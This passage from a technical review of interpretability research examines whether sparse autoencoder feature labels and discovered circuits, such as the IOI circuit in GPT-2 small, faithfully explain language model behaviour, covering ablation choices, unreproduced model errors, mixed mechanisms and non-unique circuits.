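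*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports a higher failure rate, describing about 75% of 512 highly active features in Pythia-70M as noise or spurious correlation. The study tested whether each feature helped predict if a film review was positive, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of labels. A feature for dates could fail that test and still have a good label.

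### A different dictionary gives different features

Even an accurate label describes a feature of only one dictionary. A larger dictionary for the same model often splits a feature into narrower ones, so that "maths" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, since a person can still recognise the narrower features and recombine them.

Differences between dictionaries of the same size are harder to explain away. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers that training started from. With about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. An older type of autoencoder was more stable than the newer type that most researchers prefer. Paulo and Belrose conclude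 that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activity, not a list of the features the model really uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. Features that reappear from one run to the next carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. They aren't just noise, though, because two dictionaries can cover the same small region of a model's activity with different features, just as two people can describe the same map with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

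This makes the 30% figure less alarming, but it doesn't make the labels on the unstable features trustworthy. If the region is real and the axes are arbitrary, a label for one axis describes how the autoencoder happened to divide the region.

### Good labels for a random network

Another test is to label the features of a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model then labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. Features from random networks scored lower than features from trained ones in the smallest models, but the scores overlapped in the largest, which had 6.9 billion weights.

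Accurate labels can still mislead about what a model learned in training. A random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a dictionary can contain a feature for "Tuesday", and the label "Tuesday" will predict it well. As a check, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that no word looked the same twice, and scores fell to near chance. The high scores in the random networks probably reflected structure in the text, and it would be a mistake to credit that structure to training.

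Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find much more in trained models than in random networks, and their data suggest that they do. In the later layers of trained models, features activated on a wider variety of words, while in random networks they activated on only one word or a few. The average label score did not reflect that difference, so anyone who cites a high score as evidence about a trained model should also report the score for a random one.

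### Can better labels fix this?

Some errors come from lazy labelling, and more work removes them. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents treat labels as hypotheses. The agents propose several labels for a feature, write new text to test each one, measure whether the feature activates, and revise. One feature had the public label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agents tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't".

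Han and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones for ten features in each of four layers of three models. They first measured how reliably text written from a label activates the feature. Depending on the model and layer, ordinary labels scored between 0.09 and 0.75, and the improved labels scored between 0.23 and 0.97. The gain was smaller when the labels had to predict activations on existing text, where ordinary labels scored 0.52 to 0.70 and improved labels 0.65 to 0.83. This is as one would expect, because the agents revise their labels by writing text and checking whether it activates the feature, which is close to the first measure. In the deeper layers of one model, text written from the improved labels still failed to activate the feature about three quarters of the time.

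Testing can also turn up exceptions, but only the ones that somebody thinks to try. An agent that tests "starts with S" on "sand", "silver" and "seven" would have no reason to try "short". Even if it did, an accurate label would have to list "short" and every other absorbed word as exceptions, and a label like that wouldn't explain much.

An intervention can show that a feature has an effect without showing that its label describes that effect, or that the feature is active everywhere the label applies. The other common defence of features is that researchers can use them for *steering*, which means turning a feature up or down to change what a model writes. That would be hard to do if features had nothing to do with the model's computation, and Chanin and colleagues' experiment supports a connection. Removing feature 1085 changed the model's answer about the first letter, but nobody would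 have predicted that from the label "short". Turning up 6510 might well make the model favour the letter S, and 6510 would still be inactive on "short".

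## Does a circuit that reproduces a behaviour explain it?

A circuit is meant to explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, which even a full set of accurate feature labels would not do. With the rest of the model disabled, the best-known circuit matches the model well on average, but it gets the right answer on most of the prompts that the model gets wrong.

### Twenty-six heads and a three-step rule

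In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the attention heads that carry out the IOI task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. On sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave an apple to", the model ranks the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues began with the heads that directly affected the output. They then used path patching to find the heads that fed into those, working back towards the input.

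The circuit works roughly as follows. At the second "John", three *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. Four *induction heads* send the same kind of signal by another route, with help from two *previous token heads*. At the last word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) use the signal to turn later heads' attention away from "John". Three *name movers* then attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Two *negative name movers* also attend to names but lower their scores, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong. The other eight heads are *backup name movers*, which take over when the regular name movers are removed.

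This amounts to finding the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that is left. Some of the pieces also passed individual tests. When Wang and colleagues fed names straight through the name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

But the behaviour depends on more than these 26 heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running, but when they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

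### What an average can hide

The usual measure of success on this task is the *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The *faithfulness score* compares the circuit's average difference with the model's:

*F = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty)*

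"Empty" is the average difference left when researchers ablate everything they can, including the circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model on average, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the empty term. The model's average difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's difference.

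The averages can match even when the values on individual prompts don't. Suppose the model's difference is 4 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is 9 on one and −1 on the other. Both average 4, so *F* is 1, but the circuit scores the wrong name higher on the second prompt.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this kind of spread in the IOI circuit. For each prompt, they calculated the percentage of the model's difference that the circuit recovered. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes are expected when the model's own difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it. Miller and colleagues still conclude that the circuit fails to match the model on many individual prompts.

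uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for the worst prompts. They compared the probabilities that the model and the circuit gave to every possible next word, using a measure called KL divergence, which is 0 when the two agree exactly. If the model were certain of one word, the average divergence they found for the IOI circuit (0.59) would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 55%. In the worst 1% of cases the divergence was at least 2.49, or about 8%, and the maximum was 8.83, or less than 0.02%.

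The prompts behind these failures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. The object shouldn't matter under the three-step rule, but eight of the ten worst prompts involved a necklace, a kiss or a ring. This led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso to suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. That is a guess based on a dataset with only eight objects, and the other two prompts involved a basketball.

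Not every circuit has such bad cases. The same researchers tested a published circuit for completing sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. Its maximum divergence was only 0.60, and its top answers were acceptable even on its ten worst prompts.

### The score depends on what replaces the missing parts

To run their circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. These averages contain no information about which name is correct, but they keep what the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore doesn't have to work out that a name is due. If the researchers had used zeros instead, the circuit would also have needed the parts that do this.

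Miller and colleagues recalculated the IOI score using other reasonable ways of ablating. The score fell when they replaced the averages with values from a single sentence and when they ablated at every word instead of only where a head was inactive in the circuit. It rose when they removed individual connections instead of whole heads and when they averaged over more sentences. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Removing connections at specific words, which most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, gave a median score well over 100%.

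The choice of replacement sentences matters just as much. The divergences above come from tests in which the replacement sentence had the same place and object as the original. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed these to differ, the IOI circuit's average divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15. They argue that the test is fair because the claimed mechanism doesn't use the place or the object. The test is harsh, since the rest of the model then carries information about the wrong object, but a circuit that contained everything relevant to the answer should still have diverged less.

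Each replacement defines a slightly different task, so better experiments can't settle which one is right. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so that its true mechanism was known. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zero breaks the model. Earlier researchers had thought that three automatic circuit-finding methods made mistakes on this model, but they had judged circuits found with the first kind of replacement against an answer key based on the second. With a matching key, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

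Choosing the ablation that suits the question is a reasonable answer to this problem, but it narrows the claim. The IOI circuit then explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names once it is going to write a name, but not how it completes the sentence.

### Spare parts and missing parts

Ablation can also mislead because the model's other parts respond to it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. That result alone would suggest that the name movers hardly matter, even though they do most of the copying in the intact model.

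Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion weights that had been trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a player plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways, by its direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer and by how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should have been at least as large because damage to one layer should spread to later ones.

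When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which the researchers call the *Hydra effect*. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was gone. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost score. Because the researchers ablated whole layers, this figure doesn't show how completely one head can replace another.

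Backups also make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler version of theirs without the backup or negative name movers, and its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, at least as close as the full circuit's. They then tested each circuit by knocking out the same heads in it and in the whole model. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, this should affect it and the model similarly. The simple version quickly failed this test. The full circuit passed when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads, but a search for the most damaging combinations found sets where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original effect.

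Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such concerns into three statistical tests. The circuit should score higher than the model about as often as it scores lower. Once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. The circuit should also have no unnecessary connections. Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one, and the IOI and later-year circuits passed none. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or 50% of the later-year circuit's, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

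These tests are demanding, and failing them doesn't make a circuit worthless. A circuit that gave all the model's answers but with slightly lower scores each time would fail the first test, while one whose scores were far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass it. Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and later-year circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so both clearly capture something real about the model.

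### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

All these tests mostly used prompts that the model gets right, because it gets so few wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of prompt separately. On 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 884 times. The researchers ran each circuit on all 884 of those prompts and on 10,000 of the others, and counted how often the circuit chose the same name as the model.

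They tested the 26-head circuit and circuits found by three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance, and Edge Pruning trains a set of switches on the connections. All three are designed to match the model's own output, correct or not. The results below use average values as replacements, except in the second row.

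| Circuit | *F* | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, found by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| The same, with values from single sentences | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

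An overall agreement rate would have hidden the problem. The three-step rule never makes a mistake, so it would agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts while explaining none of the model's errors. The 26-head circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8%. Two of the automatic circuits have *F* above 1, so on average they favour the correct name more strongly than the model does.

The apparent improvement on errors in the second row mostly reflects a worse circuit. With single-sentence replacements, the circuit disagrees with the model on almost 9% of the prompts that the model gets right. Over the full 100,000 prompts, that would be around 8,700 new mistakes, compared with about 360 of the model's own.

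An answer counts as wrong here only if the model prefers the other name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the same task, presumably because it also counts other words as errors. Wang and colleagues found that the model gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, so words like "the" could receive much of the rest. A circuit that reproduced all 884 errors could therefore fail to explain many of the model's other wrong answers.

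### Are the mistakes just rare or close calls?

One possible explanation is that the data contained too few errors for the software to learn from. Zhang and colleagues tested this with other tasks, including multiple-choice science questions. Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of the harder questions wrong in the data used to find its circuit. Even so, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. On the IOI task, they also gave errors half the total weight when running ACDC. The resulting circuit reproduced 37.0% of the errors, up from 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

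A better objection is that models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, so any small inaccuracy in a circuit could change the answer. To check, the researchers paired each error with a correct answer that the model had chosen by about the same margin. For some circuits, near-ties explained much of the gap between correct answers and errors. With Llama 3.1 8B on the harder science questions, one circuit reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, which was below its 54.9% rate for errors. Near-ties explained very little for the 26-head IOI circuit, which reproduced 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

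The *docstring* task is a clear exception to this pattern. A small four-layer model has to name the next argument in the description of a Python function, and it gets 35% of the prompts wrong. An EAP-IG circuit for this task reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. So a circuit doesn't have to favour correct answers, although this one missed about a third of both kinds. The result depends on the ablation. When Zhang and colleagues trained the replacement values to make the circuit match the model, it reproduced 60.0% of the errors but 89.9% of the correct answers.

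### Repairing the circuit

If the missing errors come from parts that Wang and colleagues left out, putting those parts back should restore the errors. Zhang and colleagues considered 3,574 possible additions to the 26-head circuit, each one head at one position in the sentence. They used a search that rewarded additions for reproducing errors and penalised them for making the circuit larger or spoiling too many correct answers, and it selected 63 additions.

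On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 errors. The repaired circuit reproduced 75.1% of them, up from 14.2% before the repair, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The repaired circuit therefore matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so a researcher who looked only at total agreement would hardly have noticed the difference.

The repair did more than make the circuit wrong more often. When the researchers instead added a constant bias towards the subject's name to the original circuit, with the same loss of correct answers, it reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41%. However, the repair may lose more correct answers than it first appeared to. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers' limit of 0.5.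 The repaired circuit is also more than three times as large, so it is harder to understand.

One of the recovered mistakes comes from the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The original circuit gives the right answer, "Sara", but GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Courtney". The added heads bring in information from the context, including the object, which changes the input to the S-inhibition heads at the second "Courtney". The S-inhibition heads then reduce the name movers' attention to "Courtney" by less, and the name movers copy that name.

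To test whether the object matters, the researchers took the 137 newly reproduced errors and replaced what the added heads had read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". With the rest of the computation free to respond, this restored the correct name in 107 cases. When they repeated the swap but held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. In about half of the 137 cases, then, the object affected the answer through the S-inhibition heads. The experiment doesn't show which property of a bone has this effect.

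Other errors start at the correct name. In one case where the model predicts "Vanessa" instead of "Katie", heads in the first layer change the representation of "Katie". The name movers then retrieve it less strongly and the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly, and both changes favour "Vanessa". Changing only this part of the computation reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

### Should a circuit have to explain mistakes?

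The repair partly supports the view that the original circuit explains how GPT-2 small does the task, and that the mistakes come from something else interfering. The S-inhibition heads and name movers still do what Wang and colleagues said they do, and they produce the wrong name because they receive different inputs. But the circuit does not show how the model chooses a name, because the choice also depends on the object and on early processing that the circuit leaves out.

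The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict one kind of mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They added a short sentence about Mary having a good day before the sentence in which John hands over the milk, and did the same for other pairs of names. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name (here, John) instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the increase wasn't caused just by adding text.

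Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also found that on the new prompts the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". None of the sentences they had used to find the circuit contained a second "Mary", so their account of these heads doesn't cover this case.

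## Does one task correspond to one mechanism?

One task often involves several mechanisms, at least in the small and medium-sized language models that researchers have checked. A model may handle some examples of a task one way and others another way. The usual circuit search would still produce a single circuit, which could score well on all the examples.

### Why a search returns one circuit

Methods such as EAP-IG start from a dataset that represents the task. They score every connection, or *edge*, in the model on every example, then average each edge's scores over the dataset. Researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges, usually the fewest that recover at least 80% of the model's performance.

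Averaging edge scores across prompts can blend common mechanisms together and lose rare ones. Suppose edge A scores 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, edge B does the reverse, and edge C scores 0.5 on every prompt. All three average 0.5, so they enter the circuit together. Someone who reads the finished circuit can't tell that A and B never matter on the same prompt, and may invent an explanation of how they work together. An edge that scores 1 on only 2% of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.02, so it probably drops out of the circuit.

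Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on datasets they knew mixed two tasks. For example, half of a dataset might be additions such as "10 + 50 =", and the other half might be *entity binding*, where the model reads that medicine is in box D and a rose is in box C, then has to complete "Box D contains the". They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B, kept the top 5% of edges, and calculated each circuit's faithfulness score on both tasks, where a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

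| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the first two circuits is nearly useless on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. The mixed circuit is mostly the other two joined together. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The model has about a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them can contain both.

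Blending doesn't always happen. With EAP, a cruder gradient method, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. EAP reproduced the blending in seven of the nine task pairs that Rai and colleagues tried. A circuit with a high score may therefore be a blend, but the score isn't evidence that it is.

### Variants of a single task

The result matters only if examples of a single task can differ in the same way, since nobody would mix addition prompts with box prompts by accident. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For IOI, for instance, they used three people instead of two, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For entity binding, they listed eight boxes and changed which one they asked about.

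One study found a circuit for each task variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. A transfer counted as a failure if the transferred circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the choice of test prompts could explain. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, 43 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

The seven double failures are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Four come from IOI, including three where names were replaced with letters, and the other three come from entity binding. In Llama, the circuit for the first box scored 0.52 on prompts about the eighth box, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.91. On prompts about the first box, the eighth box's circuit scored 0.79 and the first box's own circuit scored 0.97. Not all seven are this clear. In one pair, the shortfall in one direction was 5.9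 percentage points, just above the 5.3 that would still have counted as noise.

The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's or partly overlap with it. But some searches may also produce better circuits than others. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI prompts that mention the giver first scored 0.85 on passive sentences ("John was given a drink by"), while the circuit found on those sentences scored only 0.52. The giver-first circuit did better than the passive one on all seven IOI variants. This pair counts as a one-way transfer, but it mostly shows that the search on passive sentences went badly. The allowance for noise doesn't cover such cases, because the researchers estimated it by resampling the test prompts, not by repeating the search.

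Circuit overlap also supports different mechanisms within a task for only a few of the 86 pairs, and leaves the question open for most of them. Circuits found from two separate halves of the same variant's data have an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap between different variants is 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so most variants differ little more than two searches on the same variant do. The median is lower, at 0.45, for the seven pairs that transferred neither way.

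### Grouping the examples first

Rai and colleagues propose a remedy called *data-driven circuit discovery*, in which researchers sort the examples into groups before averaging anything. In their version, they record which edges matter on each example, compress that record to 20 numbers, and group similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm. They then search for a circuit in each group separately.

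This worked well on mixtures of different tasks, where every group contained examples of only one task. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven double failures. All of the IOI examples and 87–99% of the entity binding examples were in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment.

But examples might fall into different groups just because they are worded differently. A better test is whether each group's circuit works best on its own variant. That was clearly true for four of the seven pairs, though random groups showed a similar boundary for two. For pairs whose circuits transferred in one or both directions, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

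Within a single task, the researchers also had to set the number of groups by hand, because an automatic rule typically produced ten groups from only two or three variants. This is a serious limit, since someone studying a new task won't know how many mechanisms to look for. Any errors in the edge scores also carry over into the groups. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses for further testing.

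One of these hypotheses has some independent support. In GPT-2 small, the clustering roughly separated IOI prompts by whether the giver or the recipient came first, but it did not in the two larger models.

### Two families of IOI prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found the same split in GPT-2 small using a different method. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt, so they did not need to average. Starting from the components that directly affect the answer, they asked why each attention head attended to the word it did. They removed small pieces of what earlier components had written until the head's attention to that word fell below a threshold. They then traced the removed pieces, which they call *signals*, to earlier heads and repeated the process there.

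They then grouped the prompts by how similar their circuits were. GPT-2's circuits fell into two families, depending on the order of the names. In Pythia 160M, another small model, the circuits fell into more, smaller families that depended on the wording of the sentence, such as "While ..." or "Then ...".

GPT-2 uses the same name mover head for both families of prompts, but the head receives different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer is the first name, so the same signal would pick out the wrong person. For this prompt, the name mover relies on more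 general signals about repeated and parallel structure.

If this is right, the rule "find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other" gives the correct answer for both families but leaves out a cue that GPT-2 uses in only one of them. A reader could easily miss the difference in a diagram of heads and connections, because the same name mover would appear for both families.

The labels are the weakest part of this account. Only 63% of the GPT-2 signals had a label that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than it fitted random text, and Franco and colleagues describe the interpretations as suggestive. Their method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal. The grouping doesn't depend on the labels. In a multilingual model, the circuits again grouped first by name order, then by language within each order.

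### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

For arithmetic, the differences between examples are inside the MLP blocks. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network then raise the score of the right answer. On prompts that the model answers correctly, the circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

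Nikankin and colleagues looked at individual neurons in the MLP blocks and found what they call a *bag of heuristics*, rather than the general subtraction procedure one might expect, such as the digit-by-digit method children learn at school. One neuron activates on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to simpler patterns, such as an even first number.

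Many rules of this kind can together give the answer, though no single one does. If the 150–180 neuron were combined with one that favours answers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 would score highest, and a few more rules could single out 158. The model's circuit needed about 200 neurons in each of the later layers to do this well. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to that operator, so the researchers treated the single arithmetic circuit as four circuits at the level of neurons.

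The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule. This figure is generous, because a neuron could qualify if only 60% of its prompts matched, and they chose the types by looking at the neurons. The ablations are stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on other prompts. The remaining rules presumably kept many of the answers correct.

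The account explains mistakes less well. The researchers expected the model to fail on prompts that matched too few rules, but in a sample of 100 prompts, the ones it got wrong matched more rules on average than the ones it got right, though the rules pushed slightly less strongly towards the right answer. The findings also might not apply to models that read numbers one digit at a time, since the school method depends on separate digits.

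Addition had looked fairly uniform in the transfer tests. Of the five pairs of addition variants that Rai and colleagues tried, three transferred in both directions and none failed in both. This is compatible with the bag of heuristics because the circuits in these tests treat each MLP block as one unit, so two sums that use entirely different neurons in the same block can look as if they use the same mechanism.

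### "The circuit for addition"

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much the choice of unit matters. They tested five models, with up to 4 billion weights each, on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the most important 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its examples.

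A circuit is *consistent* if the same units recur from one example to the next. This is measured by *reuse*, the share of an example's own units that belong to the task's circuit. A circuit is *specific* if removing it hurts its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. The *specificity gap* is the difference between these two losses in accuracy, averaged over the other tasks. Both measures were calculated with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching (RelP), which uses different rules for passing importance back through the network.

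| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When the circuit is made of whole components, much the same parts appear on every example, so it is reasonable to speak of a single circuit but misleading to call it an addition circuit. The circuit made of neurons is an addition circuit, but it leaves out most of the neurons that matter for any one sum.

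Components are reused so often partly because the circuits are large enough to hold nearly every MLP block. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit made of the top 10% has 24 components. Circuits for single addition examples averaged 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 attention heads, and those for single IOI examples averaged 22.2 and 1.8. Both contain most of the model's MLP blocks, so consistency within each task and similarity between the two are almost inevitable. Removing that many MLP blocks would probably damage performance on almost any task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

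Some component circuits contain parts specific to one task. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that addition did not share with another task, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. Addition was the only task with such a clear result. Li and Subramani also point out that the sharing may reflect how models work, since a model could use the same general machinery for many purposes. A circuit made of that machinery would be necessary for addition but would explain little about how the model adds.

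In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons, so they were not a good compromise between neurons and components. Their mean reuse was only 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons.

For IOI, the features that did recur did not explain the model's answer. Removing all 256 left its accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own most important features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt. The second removal probably involved over a thousand features per prompt, so some of the damage may come from the number removed. But if their conclusion is right, keeping only the recurring features would give a stable circuit for IOI that leaves out how the model chooses the name.

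## When different circuits fit the same behaviour, do they describe the same mechanism?

Different circuits often describe the same mechanism. A search method may have to choose between edges that do much the same job, so two runs can return circuits that share few edges even if the model works in only one way. But two circuits can also reach the same answers by different steps, and one of them may use steps that the full model doesn't. Measuring the circuits' accuracy and overlap is not enough to tell these cases apart.

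### Every explanation of a tiny network

If a network is small enough, researchers can test every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this with networks trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output.

They began by looking for circuits and then interpreting them. They ran each possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

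The researchers also tried the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the other way round". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could stand for each intermediate step. Neurons counted as a match only if setting those neurons to the values they would have on another input changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched the network, in 159 different ways between them.

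These counts make the explanations seem more different than they are. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one unimportant connection. Labelling neurons as logic gates also treats their activity as either on or off, although it varies by degrees. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. If the cut-off for "on" is between 0 and 1, the neuron is labelled OR. If it is between 1 and 2, the neuron is labelled AND. Both labels fit, but "it adds its inputs" describes the neuron better than either.

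Still, the ambiguity grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

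### Two subgraphs that share 4% of their edges

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can find one and then deliberately look for a different one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using a method that trains a switch for each of the model's 32,491 edges. Each edge *e* has an adjustable number *l*ₑ. The function σ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, which is higher the more likely the search is to keep the edge. Training minimises a weighted sum:

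*fidelity loss + λₛ · sparsity loss + λ_c · completeness loss + λₒ · overlap loss*

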